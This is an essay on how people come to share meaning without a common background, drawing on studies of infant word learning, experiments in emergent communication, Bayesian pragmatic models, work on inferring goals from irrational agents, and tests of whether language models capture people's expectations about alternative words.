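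Samuelson and Smith (1998), in *Memory and attention make smart word learning*, suspected a simpler explanation. If something unusual happens while a child is playing with an object, the child may remember that object better and attend to it more. They repeated the procedure with 48 children aged 18 to 28 months, but made the fourth object stand out by changing the setting in a way unrelated to what the adults knew. The results were similar.

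In reply, *Two-year-olds' sensitivity to speakers' intent* (Diesendruck, Markson and colleagues, 2004) varied the reason for the change. The 72 two-year-olds learned the word if the change was intentional, but not if it was accidental. They also failed to learn it for the highlighted object if the speaker didn't know what had happened earlier. Memory and attention alone don't easily explain these results. But the children could have learned from two years with people that deliberate changes are a better guide to what people will talk about.

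### Eye contact as a sign of teaching

Csibra and Gergely (2009), in *Natural pedagogy*, start from teaching instead of shared activity. They think evolution has prepared infants to notice when somebody is addressing them, for example by making eye contact or using the high, sing-song voice that adults use with babies. Infants then expect the person to be referring to something and to be teaching them a fact about a whole kind of thing, so one demonstration of opening a milk carton can teach a child about milk cartons in general. In the blue ball example, this expectation would discourage the learner from taking the word as the name of that particular ball, but it wouldn't help them choose between "ball" and "blue".

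Csibra and Gergely suggest that this readiness evolved when people began to use tools to make other tools, because an onlooker often couldn't see what each step was for. They also describe a study in which toddlers watched a demonstrator make a toy mouse hop into a house. The toddlers usually put the mouse in the house without making it hop. They copied the hopping more often if the demonstrator had already told them that the mouse lived there, apparently because they took the hopping to be the new information.

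Later studies have cast doubt on some of the evidence from younger infants. Senju and Csibra (2008), in *Gaze following in human infants depends on communicative signals*, found that six-month-olds followed an adult's gaze to an object only if the adult had first made eye contact or spoken to them in the voice adults use with infants. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes points out that the adult's head also moved differently in the comparison without eye contact, which may have made the gaze harder to follow. *Gaze Following Is Not Dependent on Ostensive Cues* (2018) reports that 94 six-month-olds, taken as a group, followed gaze with or without such signals. Szufnarowska and colleagues had reached a similar result in 2014, and Csibra, Hernik and colleagues published a critical reply the same year. One of their objections was that the study cited a computer model as evidence for learning through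 attention, although the model contained no mechanism for attention.

Another well-known finding was that nine-month-olds remember an object's appearance if an adult has addressed them and its location if not. Silverstein, Gliga and colleagues (2019), in *Probing communication-induced memory biases in preverbal infants*, tried twice to replicate it, changing the second experiment after talking to one of the original researchers. The entry in FORRT's replication database, *Communication-induced memory biases in preverbal infants*, lists both attempts as failures, with moderate evidence of no effect.

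Heyes (2016), in *Natural Pedagogy and Cultural Pedagogy*, accepts that children are good at learning from teachers but doubts that they evolved specifically to do so. Many animals react to eye contact. Newly hatched quail chicks are more likely to approach a call that has answered their own calls, much as babies like things that respond to them. Babies may simply like high-pitched speech, and mothers raise their pitch further when their babies respond happily to it. Heyes thinks infants inherit general tendencies to bond with others and learn from them, and acquire the rest through ordinary learning. For example, infants could learn to follow a person's gaze more after eye contact if doing so leads to something interesting more often than it does without eye contact.

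### Guesses about what a word names

Children also have expectations about words. They tend to assume that a new word names a whole object (the whole-object bias) and that it applies to other objects of the same shape (the shape bias). A child who heard "Gavagai" would therefore settle on whole rabbits, as Quine's linguist did. But the same biases would lead the child to take "tam" to mean "ball" when the teacher meant "blue". Other evidence can override the biases. For example, if an adult gets things ready for a child to perform an action and then says a new word, the child tends to learn it as the name of the action.

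These biases need not be inborn. Smith, Colunga and Yoshida, in *Knowledge as Process*, describe how a cue makes people notice and learn about whatever has accompanied it in the past. Smith and colleagues (2003) use this learned attention to explain why children attend to shape when a new word sounds like a noun, and to colour or texture when it sounds like an adjective. So "This is a tam" would direct an English-speaking child towards the object's shape, and "This is a tam one" towards its colour. The child can learn these habits without reading anyone's intentions, but must hear a language in which nouns and adjectives follow this pattern.

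Bohn, Tessler and colleagues (2021) studied how children combine clues to a word's meaning in *How young children integrate information sources to infer the meaning of words*. In a storybook on a tablet, an animal asked for an object using a made-up word. The child could choose a familiar object, such as a duck, or an unfamiliar one. An animal that wanted the duck would probably have said "duck", so the word more likely meant the other object. This clue was weaker when the familiar object was something like a chess pawn, because fewer children knew its name. As a further clue, one of the two objects had appeared while the animal was away, so it was new to the animal.

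Bohn and colleagues first measured how strongly 148 children aged two to four responded to these clues in simpler tasks. They then used an RSA-style model, with a prior that depended on which object was new to the speaker, to predict how 220 other children of the same ages would combine them. The predictions explained 79% of the variation across ages and conditions. Versions of the model that ignored word knowledge, common ground or the speaker's informativeness assigned the children's choices a probability at least $10^{35}$ times lower.

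They also tested a model in which children draw one conclusion from the word and another from novelty, then take a weighted average. As an invented example, suppose the word alone would give the unfamiliar object a probability of 75%, and novelty alone 60%. Any average of the two lies between them. The RSA-style model instead multiplies the odds, 3 to 1 by 3 to 2, to get 9 to 2, or 82%. Children's choices fitted the RSA-style model much better. When both models were fitted to all the data, it explained 87% of the variation and the averaging model explained 78%.

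The best model assumes that children become more sensitive to each clue as they get older, but combine the clues in the same way throughout. If that is right, the improvement between the ages of two and four is mostly in the input to the inference. The model doesn't explain where that input comes from. Bohn and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot distinguish common ground from anything else that makes an object stand out. The children also had only two objects to choose from, and never had to decide whether a word meant an object, its colour or one of its parts.

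### A teacher who shows only the squeaker

Bonawitz and colleagues, who found that teaching can limit what children discover, gave 85 preschoolers a toy made of coloured pipes. It had a tube that squeaked, a hidden light, a pad that played music and a mirror inside a pipe. What the children saw before they played affected how many of the other three functions they found:

| What the child saw | Other functions found, on average |
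|---|---|
| An adult taught the child about the squeaker | 0.72 |
| The adult did the same but broke off and left | 1.30 |
| An adult seemed to find the squeaker by accident | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 1.15 |

If the toy had only squeaked, assuming the lesson was complete would have saved the children time. But the assumption misled them, because the experimenter knew all four functions and deliberately showed only one. Eye contact and friendly talk alone did not produce the effect, since the adult who broke off the lesson had used both.

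In a second experiment, 64 preschoolers either had a lesson themselves or watched someone else's. On average, they found 0.50 of the other functions after their own lesson, 0.75 after watching another child's, and 1.31 after watching an adult teach their parent. They seem to have assumed that a lesson for another child would suit them too, while a lesson for a parent might leave out what the parent already knew. They may also have paid less attention to the parent's lesson, though they learned about the squeaker equally well.

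Bass, Colantonio, Bonawitz and colleagues (2025) did not find the effect in an online version of the task, reported in *Children's sensitivity to automatic behavior relates to pedagogical reasoning*. The 114 children, aged three to seven, made 18% of their clicks on the demonstrated function after a lesson and 20% after an apparent accident, a small difference in the opposite direction from the effect. Bass and colleagues think their online task failed to make children reason about teaching. That is plausible, because several earlier studies had found the effect, but this explanation suggests that children don't make the assumption about every demonstration they see.

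### A general mechanism or a human upbringing

This evidence answers the charge of circularity well, because an infant can look at faces, follow a gaze or join in a tidying game without first working out what anybody means. It also shows where the regress can stop. If adult and infant both turn towards whatever has just moved, neither needs another clue to interpret the first.

Whether it also answers the charge of dependence is less clear. If children begin with general mechanisms, such as noticing what is new and learning which cues go together, then almost any learner could begin the same way. The shared input would be so weak that the presupposition argument would lose most of its force. Heyes and Smith support this reading, and the failed replications make a specialised inborn system somewhat less likely.

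On the other reading, children succeed because they have much the same senses as the adults around them and grow up in their company. Liebal and colleagues note that apes often follow a person's point to a container without seeming to realise that it means there is food inside. Dogs' bodies are much less like ours than apes' are, yet according to Heyes, adult pet dogs follow people's gaze in much the same way as the infants in Senju and Csibra's study. Heyes attributes this to life with people, though breeding may also have played a part. The comparison weakly suggests that upbringing matters more than body, since following a gaze is a much simpler skill than understanding why someone is pointing.

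The two readings are compatible, because a general mechanism still has to learn from something. English-speaking children attend to shape partly because the people around them use nouns for things of the same shape. Children raised among people who named things by weight would presumably learn to notice weight and find the lesson about "tam" much harder.

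## How people communicate when they share little

When two Fuegian islanders met the explorer James Cook, they came forward, showed him some large sticks and threw them away. Cook took this as a sign of peace, and they were soon eating together on his ship. Misyak, Noguchi and Chater (2016) retell the story in *Instantaneous Conventions* to show how well people can communicate with almost no conventions in common.

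Such encounters suggest a second reply to the presupposition argument, which is that people can create common ground by communicating. Two people who share very little at first might settle one thing, then rely on it to settle the next. Premise 5 could still be true of each inference, since each uses a ranking it didn't produce. But the conversation as a whole would produce much of what the later inferences need.

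To find out how little people can start with, experimenters have taken away language and other ready-made signals.

### Drawing without letters or pictures

Galantucci (2005), in *An Experimental Study of the Emergence of Human Communication Systems*, had ten pairs of adults play a video game at separate computers. The game had four rooms, each with its own icon on the floor, and players could see only the room they were in. They won a round if they ended up in the same room after changing rooms at most once each. Guessing would work half the time but lose a point per round on average, because a win added two points and a loss subtracted four. The score also dropped by a point a minute. Pairs started with 50 points and had to reach 100.

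Players could communicate only by drawing on a pad that did not record the pen's up-and-down movement. The line drifted down the screen at a constant speed and soon faded, so letters, numbers and most pictures came out as squiggles.

Nine of the ten pairs reached 100 points within three hours, after 76 minutes on average. Three pairs numbered the rooms and drew the matching number of strokes. Four based their signs on the icons, for example by drawing one stroke for each corner. Two drew a line on the left or right of the panel to show which side of the map they were on. Since signs could work by describing any of these things, partners probably often had to converge on one during the game, which counts against a strict version of premise 4.

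Early in the game, four pairs stopped playing to tour the rooms together, drawing a sign in each. All four finished within 48 minutes, while every other pair took at least 80. The tour worked much like the candle that Ann and Bob could both see. When both players were in the same room, that room was the obvious thing to name, and the sign changed when they moved to another room.

The experimenters stopped the remaining pair after more than 160 minutes. One player had been using the same sign for both the room they were in and the room they were about to enter. The partner tried many times to settle on one meaning, but the first player took no notice. One of the nine successful pairs also needed repeated hints, because one player thought the game depended on luck.

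Although the players had no code, they shared a lot. They knew they had received the same instructions in ordinary language, and they could all count and recognise a triangle. Most importantly, both could see the score. This is one way to stop the regress, because they could tell from the score whether a guess had worked without having to interpret each other.

### Showing that a movement is a message

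Galantucci's players knew that anything on the drawing panel was a message. Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie (2009), in *Signalling signalhood and the emergence of communication*, removed that knowledge too. Each player moved a stick figure around a box of four coloured squares. Both players could see both figures move, but each could see only their own box's colours. They scored a point if they finished on the same colour, and the two boxes always had at least one colour in common. The colours changed at random every round. Players could send messages only by moving their figures, which they also had to do to reach a square.

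Seven of the 12 pairs managed to communicate within about 40 minutes. Their longest runs of points ranged from 14 to 83, while the other five pairs never scored more than 7 in a row. Five of the successful pairs got there in roughly the same way:

1. Both players got into the habit of going straight to one colour, often red, whenever they had it.
2. A player with no red square did something odd, such as moving back and forth, to tell the partner so.
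3. The partner noticed and tried another colour. After a few rounds they settled on, say, blue.
4. The odd movement came to mean "blue", and the players easily added movements for the other colours.

Moving back and forth stands out only to someone who expects a direct route. To find out how much the habit of always choosing red mattered, Scott-Phillips and colleagues ran another 12 pairs in a version where that habit no longer worked. After a pair scored on a colour, that colour was never available to both players in the next round. Only two of the 12 pairs succeeded.

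In all six pairs where a player tried to signal against the background of a favourite colour, the partner understood. The partner understood in only three of the 11 other pairs where somebody tried to signal. The pairs with a favourite colour may have been better at the game, so the comparison between the two versions is stronger evidence.

The players produced most of their common ground as they played, turning a habit into a signal and the signal into a code. But they needed the habit first, and most pairs failed to communicate when it was harder to form. They also started with a common goal, identical boxes and the knowledge that the colours were random. Scott-Phillips and colleagues suggest that a human tendency to notice red also helped, and they expect such shared preferences to matter more outside the laboratory, where a signal could mean many more things.

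### One token with two meanings

Misyak and colleagues tested whether people could create a convention without building up to it gradually. In their game, a sender can see which of three boxes contain bananas and which contain scorpions. A receiver has to open the boxes with bananas, using one axe per box, but can't see inside. The sender can communicate only by putting tokens on boxes. Shadows on the ground show both players how many bananas and scorpions there are, unless a wall hides the shadows from the receiver.

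The 22 students who played got a new random partner every round. When there were two bananas and two tokens, senders marked both bananas 98% of the time. With only one token, what they did depended on the rest of the scene. The table shows how often they marked the scorpion instead, in this experiment and in a second one without feedback:

| Two bananas, one scorpion, one token | With feedback | Without feedback |
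|---|---|---|
| Two axes | 91% | 56% |
| Two axes, and a wall hides the shadows | 48% | 23% |
| One axe | 32% | 38% |

If a lone token means "banana here", the receiver gets one banana and has to guess where the other is. If it means "scorpion here", the receiver can safely open both of the other boxes. In the first experiment, senders most often marked the scorpion, even the first time the situation came up. The players had worked out a new meaning for the token from the task, without any agreement and against their usual practice. When the receiver had one axe and so could get only one banana, senders mostly went back to marking a banana.

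This is probably the best evidence that reasoning can create a convention on the spot. But the payoffs do not favour the convention people chose over the others. The receiver would have learned just as much from a convention in which the scorpion is in the next box along from the token. With three boxes, there are six equally informative ways to pair each position of the scorpion with a different position of the token. People chose the one in which the token refers to the box it sits on, presumably because that occurred to everyone first.

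The game also shows how such reasoning fails. When the wall hid the shadows, senders still marked the scorpion on nearly half the trials, although the receiver couldn't know that there were two bananas. In the second experiment, 16 senders and 16 receivers played on different days and never learned how they had done. When there were two axes, receivers treated a lone token as marking the scorpion only 45% of the time. They couldn't tell what the sender had meant, so sender and receiver would both have used the new convention in only about 25% of those rounds (0.56 × 0.45). All the players were students at the same university who had heard the rules and practised both roles.

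A shared task can also settle what an ambiguous word means. In an example from *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (2021), someone at a table exclaims "The glass!" and the other person moves her glass away from the edge. In a simulation, one agent knew which of nine objects the pair had to reach but could mention only its shape or its colour. Agents that interpreted the message by asking what would be sensible for the pair to do achieved 71.5% of the best possible payoff, compared with 3.7% for an adapted RSA model. The successful agents needed very little information from the words because the modellers had given them the same map, costs and goal.

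### How descriptions get shorter

People who already share a language use it to build common ground with a particular partner. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) put a screen between the students in each of eight pairs and gave both students the same 12 abstract figures. One student described the figures in order so that the other could arrange them to match. Each pair did this six times.

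In the first round, one student said that a figure looked like a person ice skating with two arms out in front. By the fourth, the description was just "the ice skater". On average, descriptions fell from 41 words to 8, and students misplaced only 2% of the figures.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain this by treating a description as a proposal that the listener can accept, ask to have expanded or replace with another. Once both people have accepted a description, they can rely on it next time. They mention earlier work by Krauss and Weinheimer in which descriptions got shorter only if the listener could reply, which suggests that speakers weren't simply getting bored or more practised.

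A description that works with one partner may mean nothing to a stranger. In *From Partners to Populations*, Hawkins, Franke and colleagues propose that people keep track of what words mean to each partner and gradually use this to infer what those words mean to the whole community. If people ignored who they were talking to, they would use their shortest descriptions with a stranger, whereas learning only about individuals would leave them starting from scratch with each new partner.

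The researchers put 92 people into groups of four, and each person played a similar game with the other three in turn. Descriptions got shorter as each pair played and longer again when partners changed, but each new pairing started with shorter descriptions than the last. Each group also converged on its own words for the figures, which practice alone would not explain. Davidson thought that a hearer's passing theory applied only to one speaker on one occasion. These results suggest that the hearer carries some of it into the prior theory for the next speaker.

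In another experiment, Hawkins and colleagues replaced English with 16 nonsense words. One player saw which of four objects was the target and sent a single word to the listener, who chose an object. Both then found out whether the choice was right. Listeners were right 19% of the time on the first trial, no better than chance. Most pairs eventually developed a working vocabulary, but even with feedback after every word, 29 of the 127 were still below 75% accuracy in the last quarter of the game.

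### Asking what someone meant

When listeners notice that something has gone wrong, they can say "Huh?", repeat a word in a puzzled tone or ask a question, and the speaker can try again. Linguists call this repair. In a sample of 12 languages from eight families, listeners asked for repair about once every 1.4 minutes on average.

A student in Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's study called a figure "the rabbit". The listener answered with a drawn-out "Uh", and the speaker added that it was asleep, with its ears and head pointing down, which was enough for the listener to identify it. The speaker's first guess about what the listener would see was wrong, but the listener's reply gave the speaker a chance to improve it.

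Repair weakens premise 4 a good deal. Speaker and hearer don't need rankings that lead to the right reading on the first attempt, as long as they can notice a mistake and understand the correction. Dingemanse and Enfield (2024), in *Interactive repair and the foundations of language*, say that repair underpins the robustness and flexibility of human language. Mills and Redeker (2023) report in *Self-Repair Increases Referential Coordination* that when speakers correct themselves, it also helps them and their hearers coordinate on what they are referring to.

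The correction still has to mean something to the person who receives it. The public radio station WCBE reports that listeners usually ask the most specific question they can, so they say "Who?" instead of "Huh?" if they missed only a name. To ask "Who?", a listener must have understood that the speaker was talking about a person. Someone who understood nothing can only say "Huh?", which leaves the speaker to guess what the trouble was. Galantucci's unsuccessful pair had a different problem. One player kept offering corrections that the other didn't take up.

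### Misunderstandings that don't show

Repair can't begin until somebody notices a problem. *Grounding in communication* (1991) describes a man who calls his feet "my dogs". If he says that his dogs are tired, a friend who thinks he owns two dogs might say "Poor things" and change the subject. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs treat carrying on in this way as a signal that the listener believes she has understood, but add that she may be mistaken or pretending.

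The effect on communication can be large. Suppose a hearer finds the right reading 60% of the time, only half of the mistakes come to light, and each one that does leads to a fresh attempt with the same chances. The overall probability of success, $s$, is then

$$s=0.6+0.4\times0.5\times s$$

which gives 0.75. The hearer will be wrong a quarter of the time however patient both people are. If every mistake came to light, they would always succeed in the end.

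Two people can interpret a sign differently without finding out, if their interpretations agree in every case they have met so far. One of Galantucci's pairs went on to play on a larger map and made up a sign for the room in the bottom right corner. One player seemed to read it as "below the room above" and the other as "across from the room on the left". On a regular grid these are the same room, so the difference never caused a misunderstanding. On a map with a gap in it, the players might have gone to different places.

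The same could happen with "tam". Suppose the learner has worked out that it is a colour word but thinks it covers green as well as blue. Teacher and learner sort a hundred blocks together, all of them red, yellow or blue, and agree about every one. When somebody then hands them a green cup, the learner calls it "tam" and the teacher doesn't, although neither has changed what they mean by the word.

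If one object in 20 were green and objects came up at random, the chance of seeing no green ones would be about 21% in 30 objects and less than 1% in a hundred. If none were green, a difference in how two people would describe green objects would never show. Hawkins and colleagues found that players who never had to tell two shades of a colour apart most often ended up with one word for both. This was efficient for the game, but playing it gave them no way to find out whether they would agree about a third shade.

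A careful learner could hold up something green and ask whether it was also "tam" before the answer mattered. But "tam" might differ from "blue" in countless other ways, such as whether it applies to a blue shadow or to a blue thing in the dark, and the learner can ask only about the differences that come to mind.

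## Inferring the background along with the message

A learner who doesn't know what matters to the speaker could treat that as another unknown, and work it out together with the message. When the teacher holds up the blue ball and says "tam", let $q$ be the question she is answering, $m$ the meaning she has in mind and $u$ what she says and does. Then

$$P(m,q\mid u)\propto P(u\mid m,q)\,P(m\mid q)\,P(q)$$

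$P(q)$ is how likely the learner thought each question was before the lesson, for example whether the teacher would name a colour or a thing. $P(m\mid q)$ is how likely each meaning is given the question, such as "blue" or "red" if the teacher is naming a colour. $P(u\mid m,q)$ is how likely a teacher with that question and meaning would be to say and do what this teacher did. Multiplying the three terms and adding up the products over all the questions gives the relative probability of each meaning.

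Suppose the learner starts out 80% sure that a teacher is naming a thing and 20% sure that she is naming a colour. She then puts a hand round the ball. Suppose also that teachers do this in 30% of lessons about colours and 5% of lessons about things. The products are $0.2\times0.3=0.06$ for a colour and $0.8\times0.05=0.04$ for a thing, so the learner is now 60% sure that she is naming a colour. The gesture has changed the probabilities of the question and the meaning together, without the learner having to settle either first. If this works in general, inference can produce some of the shared background that, according to premise 5, it can only use.

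### A kettle for 10,000 dollars

The best-known model of this kind explains exaggeration. In the basic RSA model a speaker never says anything false, so a listener who hears that a kettle cost 10,000 dollars has to believe it. Kao, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Nonliteral understanding of number words*, made two changes. What the speaker conveys can include her attitude to the price as well as the price itself, and she may care about getting only one of them across. Pyro's *Understanding Hyperbole using RSA*, a programming tutorial, puts these topics as questions: "how expensive was it?" and "how am I feeling about the price?" The listener infers the price $s$, the attitude $a$ and the topic $g$ together:

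$$L_1(s,a\mid u)\propto\sum_g P(s)\,P(a\mid s)\,P(g)\,S_1(u\mid s,a,g)$$

The reasoning goes like this:

1. A literal listener would believe the figure of 10,000 dollars, and would conclude that the speaker probably thinks the kettle was too expensive.
2. The sentence is therefore useful to a speaker who only wants to convey that opinion, even though it is false.
3. The pragmatic listener knows that kettles hardly ever cost that much, so an annoyed buyer of an ordinary kettle is the more likely explanation.

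In a small version with invented numbers, a kettle costs either $50 or $10,000 and the speaker can say either figure. Buyers find the cheap one too expensive 10% of the time and the other one 90% of the time. Price and attitude are equally likely topics. Two listeners who hear "10,000 dollars" and reason in exactly the same way can reach very different conclusions:

| Probability after hearing "10,000 dollars" | Listener who thinks 1 kettle in 1,000 costs that much | Listener who thinks both prices equally likely |
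|---|---|---|
| The kettle cost $10,000 | 1% | 91% |
| The speaker finds it too expensive | 50% | 90% |
| Her topic was her attitude | 99% | 50% |

The first listener works out the topic from the sentence, but the second, who knows nothing about kettles, learns nothing about the topic and believes the stated price.

Kao and colleagues tested the full model on kettles, watches and laptops, with ten prices from $50 to $10,001. Its predictions correlated at 0.97 with the prices that 120 people inferred, and at 0.78 with other people's judgements of the speaker's attitude. Without inference about the topic, the model interpreted every figure literally, even though it included information about which attitudes usually go with which prices. The model also failed to reproduce people's judgements about exaggeration when all prices were equally likely beforehand.

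The model's price information came from 30 online participants, who rated how likely each item was to cost each amount. Thirty participants also rated how likely a buyer would be to consider the item too expensive at each price. The modellers supplied the list of topics and made them equally likely. The people in the main experiment also got a hint about the topic, because they read that a friend had asked the buyer whether the item was expensive. So the model is good evidence that people can pick out the right topic from a short list when they know the subject, but it doesn't explain how they get the list.

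### Doubts about the words and the speaker

Listeners can also be unsure what the words mean. Bergen and colleagues give their listener several possible dictionaries. In one, "some" has its ordinary meaning, in another it means "some but not all", and in a third it means "all". The listener works out what a speaker would say with each dictionary $D$ and then averages over them:

$$L_1(w\mid u)\propto P(w)\sum_D P(D)\,S_1(u\mid w,D)$$

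where $w$ is a state of the world. In their example, students have taken a test. With the settings that Bergen and colleagues use, one round of reasoning makes a listener who hears "some" about 70% sure that not everybody passed, but no dictionary gets a probability above 47%. The listener can therefore understand the message fairly well without settling what the word means. However, every dictionary is a narrower version of one that both parties already know, and they also agree beforehand about how likely each test result is.

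A third thing to be unsure about is how carefully the speaker chose her words. Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025), in *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, showed people a red square, a red triangle and another object. The speaker could send "red" or "triangle", but had no message for "square". A careful speaker who meant the triangle would send "triangle", so "red" should mean the square. A speaker who picked any true message at random would send "red" for the triangle half the time. If $r$ is the probability that the speaker is careful, then

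$$P(\text{square}\mid\text{“red”})=\frac{2}{3-r}$$

which rises from two thirds to one as $r$ goes from zero to one.

On average, people gave the intended object 71% when they believed an adult had sent the message and 57% when they believed a four-year-old had. In a larger second experiment, the averages were 71% and 62%. The difference is in the right direction, but both averages for the child are below two thirds, the lowest value the model allows. Mayn and colleagues suspect that people reason less deeply when they imagine a child, which would be simpler than working out what a careless speaker might do. Two participants tried to guess which color a child would prefer or notice, and one chose red while the other chose blue.

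Children can also allow for a teacher's mistaken view of their ability. In *Do You Know What I Know?*, Bass, Mahaffey and Bonawitz (2021) had 60 children aged six to eight play a matching game that they could complete only halfway. A teacher then saw either their true score or one that was too high or too low, and described three new games as too easy, just right or much too hard for them. When she had seen the true score, 16 of 20 children chose the game she called just right. When the score was too low, 11 of 20 chose the one she called much too hard. When it was too high, 9 of 20 chose the one she called too easy, and 10 still chose the one she called just right.

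The children had watched the experimenter put the wrong score on the screen, so they didn't have to infer the teacher's mistake from her advice. Mayn and colleagues likewise told their participants who the speaker was. These experiments show that people can use a difference in background they already know about, which is easier than discovering one.

### Moving the problem up a level

All these models need a prior over backgrounds, and inferring that prior would require another prior. The regress stops only at a prior the learner did not infer, and that prior must give some weight to the speaker's actual background.

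Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, accepts this but replies that it is true of every learner. Any rule for adding a new hypothesis defines a larger space that already contains that hypothesis. The important distinction is between the hypotheses a learner is considering and those it could represent, which Perfors calls the latent space. An English typewriter could produce *The Tempest* even if nobody has typed it yet, but it could never produce a poem in Russian.

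This makes the requirement much milder. The teacher who overlooked "ball" could have thought of it, as could anyone who can see shapes. But a person still has to think of some hypotheses before others, and two people with the same latent space may think of them in different orders. Shared salience then matters as an order of search, as it did in Wilson and Sperber's account.

A learner can also improve its prior over backgrounds quickly. Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2010), in *Learning a Theory of Causality*, simulated an ideal learner that observed 50 systems of four variables each. The learner had to work out what caused what in each system, as well as general principles of causation, such as that an outside intervention doesn't depend on anything inside the system. It began by treating 691 possible theories as equally likely. In most runs it found the right theory with fewer than 30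 observations per system, often before it had worked out the individual systems. Goodman and colleagues call this the "blessing of abstraction", and it happens because observations of every system are evidence about the general theory.

Words could work in the same way. Suppose a teacher names either only colours or only shapes, and the learner has no idea which. If the examples for each word favour colour by 2 to 1, one word makes the learner 67% sure that the teacher is naming colours. Ten words raise the odds to 1,024 to 1, although the learner may still not know whether "tam" covers green. A learner who started out giving colours a one-in-a-million chance would reach roughly even odds after 20 words and be more than 99.9% sure after 30.

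This is probably the best formal reply to the presupposition argument, because a very weak shared input can grow into a strong one. It works only if the examples favour the right background and the teacher keeps the same habit from word to word. In the simulation, the right theory was on the list from the start, and the learner could see a feature that marked interventions perfectly. Goodman and colleagues suggest that infants might have simple built-in detectors for interventions, such as a feeling of having caused something.

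None of this helps if the true background has no weight at all. Suppose a learner considers only two possibilities, that "tam" depends on an object's weight or on its distance from the window. In fact it means "blue". Weight happens to predict the teacher's use of the word 60% of the time, and distance 50%. If the learner knows these rates and weight has been right for 300 of 500 objects, the odds in its favour are

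$$\frac{0.6^{300}\times0.4^{200}}{0.5^{500}}\approx 23{,}600$$

The learner is now almost certain about weight but still wrong about two objects in five. These errors might show that something is missing, but the odds will never favour colour. Adding another level to the model helps only if at least one background at that level allows for colour.

### Goals and biases that explain the same behaviour

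A learner can fail even if its prior leaves nothing out. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a learner that wants to know a person's goals but doesn't know how rational the person is. They represent the goals as a reward function $R$, and the person's way of turning goals into actions, with all its biases, as a "planner" $p$. Together these produce the person's policy $\pi$, which says what the person would do in every situation:

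$$p(R)=\pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann assume, in the learner's favour, that it already knows the whole policy. Every pair of planner and goals that produces the policy then fits perfectly, so further observation can't change the odds between them. And for any goals, some planner produces the policy. Whatever a helper does, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some possible goals.

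Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the goals. Three absurd explanations do very well on this measure:

- The person has no goals and just acts this way.
- The person's only goal in each situation is to do whatever they actually do, and they always achieve it.
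- The person's goal is to avoid doing whatever they actually do, and they always choose the worst option.

Each needs only a few lines more than a program for the behaviour itself. No explanation can be much shorter than that program, because the behaviour follows from any planner and goals in one easy step. A sensible explanation would probably be longer, because it would have to specify the size of each bias, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate or for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation would be longer, but they don't prove it.

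Another of their results doesn't depend on it. Suppose the demonstrator at the lawn wants to protect the grass and is fairly good at getting what they want. Reversing both the goal and the skill gives a demonstrator who wants to ruin the grass and is correspondingly bad at it. The two explanations are almost equally simple and predict the same behaviour in every situation. A learner could use either one to predict the demonstrator, but a robot gardener that believed the second might dig up the lawn.

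In a less strange example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She might want his money and think the odds favour her. Or she might want to flatter him by letting him win, and think his confidence means he has the better hand. Somebody could tell which from the steps of her reasoning, but only if they knew what each step stood for.

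People often agree in their judgements of one another's goals and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions not learned from observation, which they call normative assumptions. This supports something close to premise 5 for goals, although their simplicity results depend on using a reasonable programming language. It doesn't show that the assumptions must be numerous or detailed, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set will be enough.

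### Whether telling people helps

A person cannot settle the matter by saying what they want. The learner in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument already has that evidence, because a complete policy includes everything the person would say. If the demonstrator says "I want to protect the grass", the reversed explanation fits too, because someone who wanted to ruin the grass and always chose badly would mislead anyone who could help them ruin it. Quine's linguist could make a similar double mistake. If the linguist confused "yes" with "no" and also took "Gavagai" to mean "no rabbit", all the answers would still fit.

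The reversed explanation fails if the learner assumes that people usually try to make themselves understood and are reasonably good at it. This is Grice's cooperative principle, used as a normative assumption. Communicative evidence therefore still requires a normative assumption, but a fairly modest one that isn't specific to lawns or grass and applies to many speakers and subjects. Once a learner accepts it and knows enough of the language, people can describe their biases as well as their goals. For example, a shopper can say that they keep buying flashy packets and wish they didn't.

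A learner could also start with tasks where it already knows what the person wants, much as Galantucci's players started from a shared score. It could study the person's mistakes on those tasks and expect similar mistakes on others. Armstrong and Mindermann mention early work that assumes people are roughly rational and then adjusts the planner to fit their behaviour. Skalse and Abate showed that such assumptions still have to be accurate where it matters.

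Cooperative people can also describe themselves incorrectly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people overlook some of their own biases, and that the order of questions can change what they say about their values. A learner who trusts everything a sincere speaker says will learn those mistakes too.

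## Whether language models have learned the shared background

Armstrong and Mindermann's learner was given everything one person would do, but no other source for the assumptions that people share. A large language model has another source, because it is trained to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. Predicting well requires learning which words people choose between, what they bother to mention and what they usually want. So when somebody asks the model to interpret a remark, it may already have the alternatives and rankings that pragmatic inference requires.

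This reply is consistent with all five premises of the presupposition argument, including the dependence of pragmatic inference on shared input. The objection is only to the conclusion's assumption that the learner lacks that input, the lists and rankings. It is plausible that a model has them, partly because its prior comes from the right population. Quine's linguist had to assume that the speaker found the same things worth naming, whereas a model has learned from what millions of people named. But a model could have learned only some of the inputs.

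### What the speaker could have said

People draw some implicatures much more readily than others. In one set of tests, everybody took "sometimes" to imply "not always", but only 4% took "ugly" to imply "not hideous". *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences* (Hu, Levy and colleagues, 2023) tests whether this depends on how strongly a hearer expects the unspoken word as an alternative. It uses two early language models, BERT and GPT-2, to estimate those expectations. GPT-2, for example, received the words "The elephant is big, but not" and gave a probability for each word that could come next. If "enormous" was likely, people told that an elephant is big should be more inclined to infer that it isn't enormous.

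Hu and colleagues compared the estimates with people's inferences about 148 pairs of words from four earlier studies. The probability of the exact word predicted the inferences in only one study. A second measure, which also counted words with similar meanings, such as "huge" for "enormous", predicted them in three, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.42. This fits Buccola and colleagues' suggestion that the alternatives people consider are concepts more than words.

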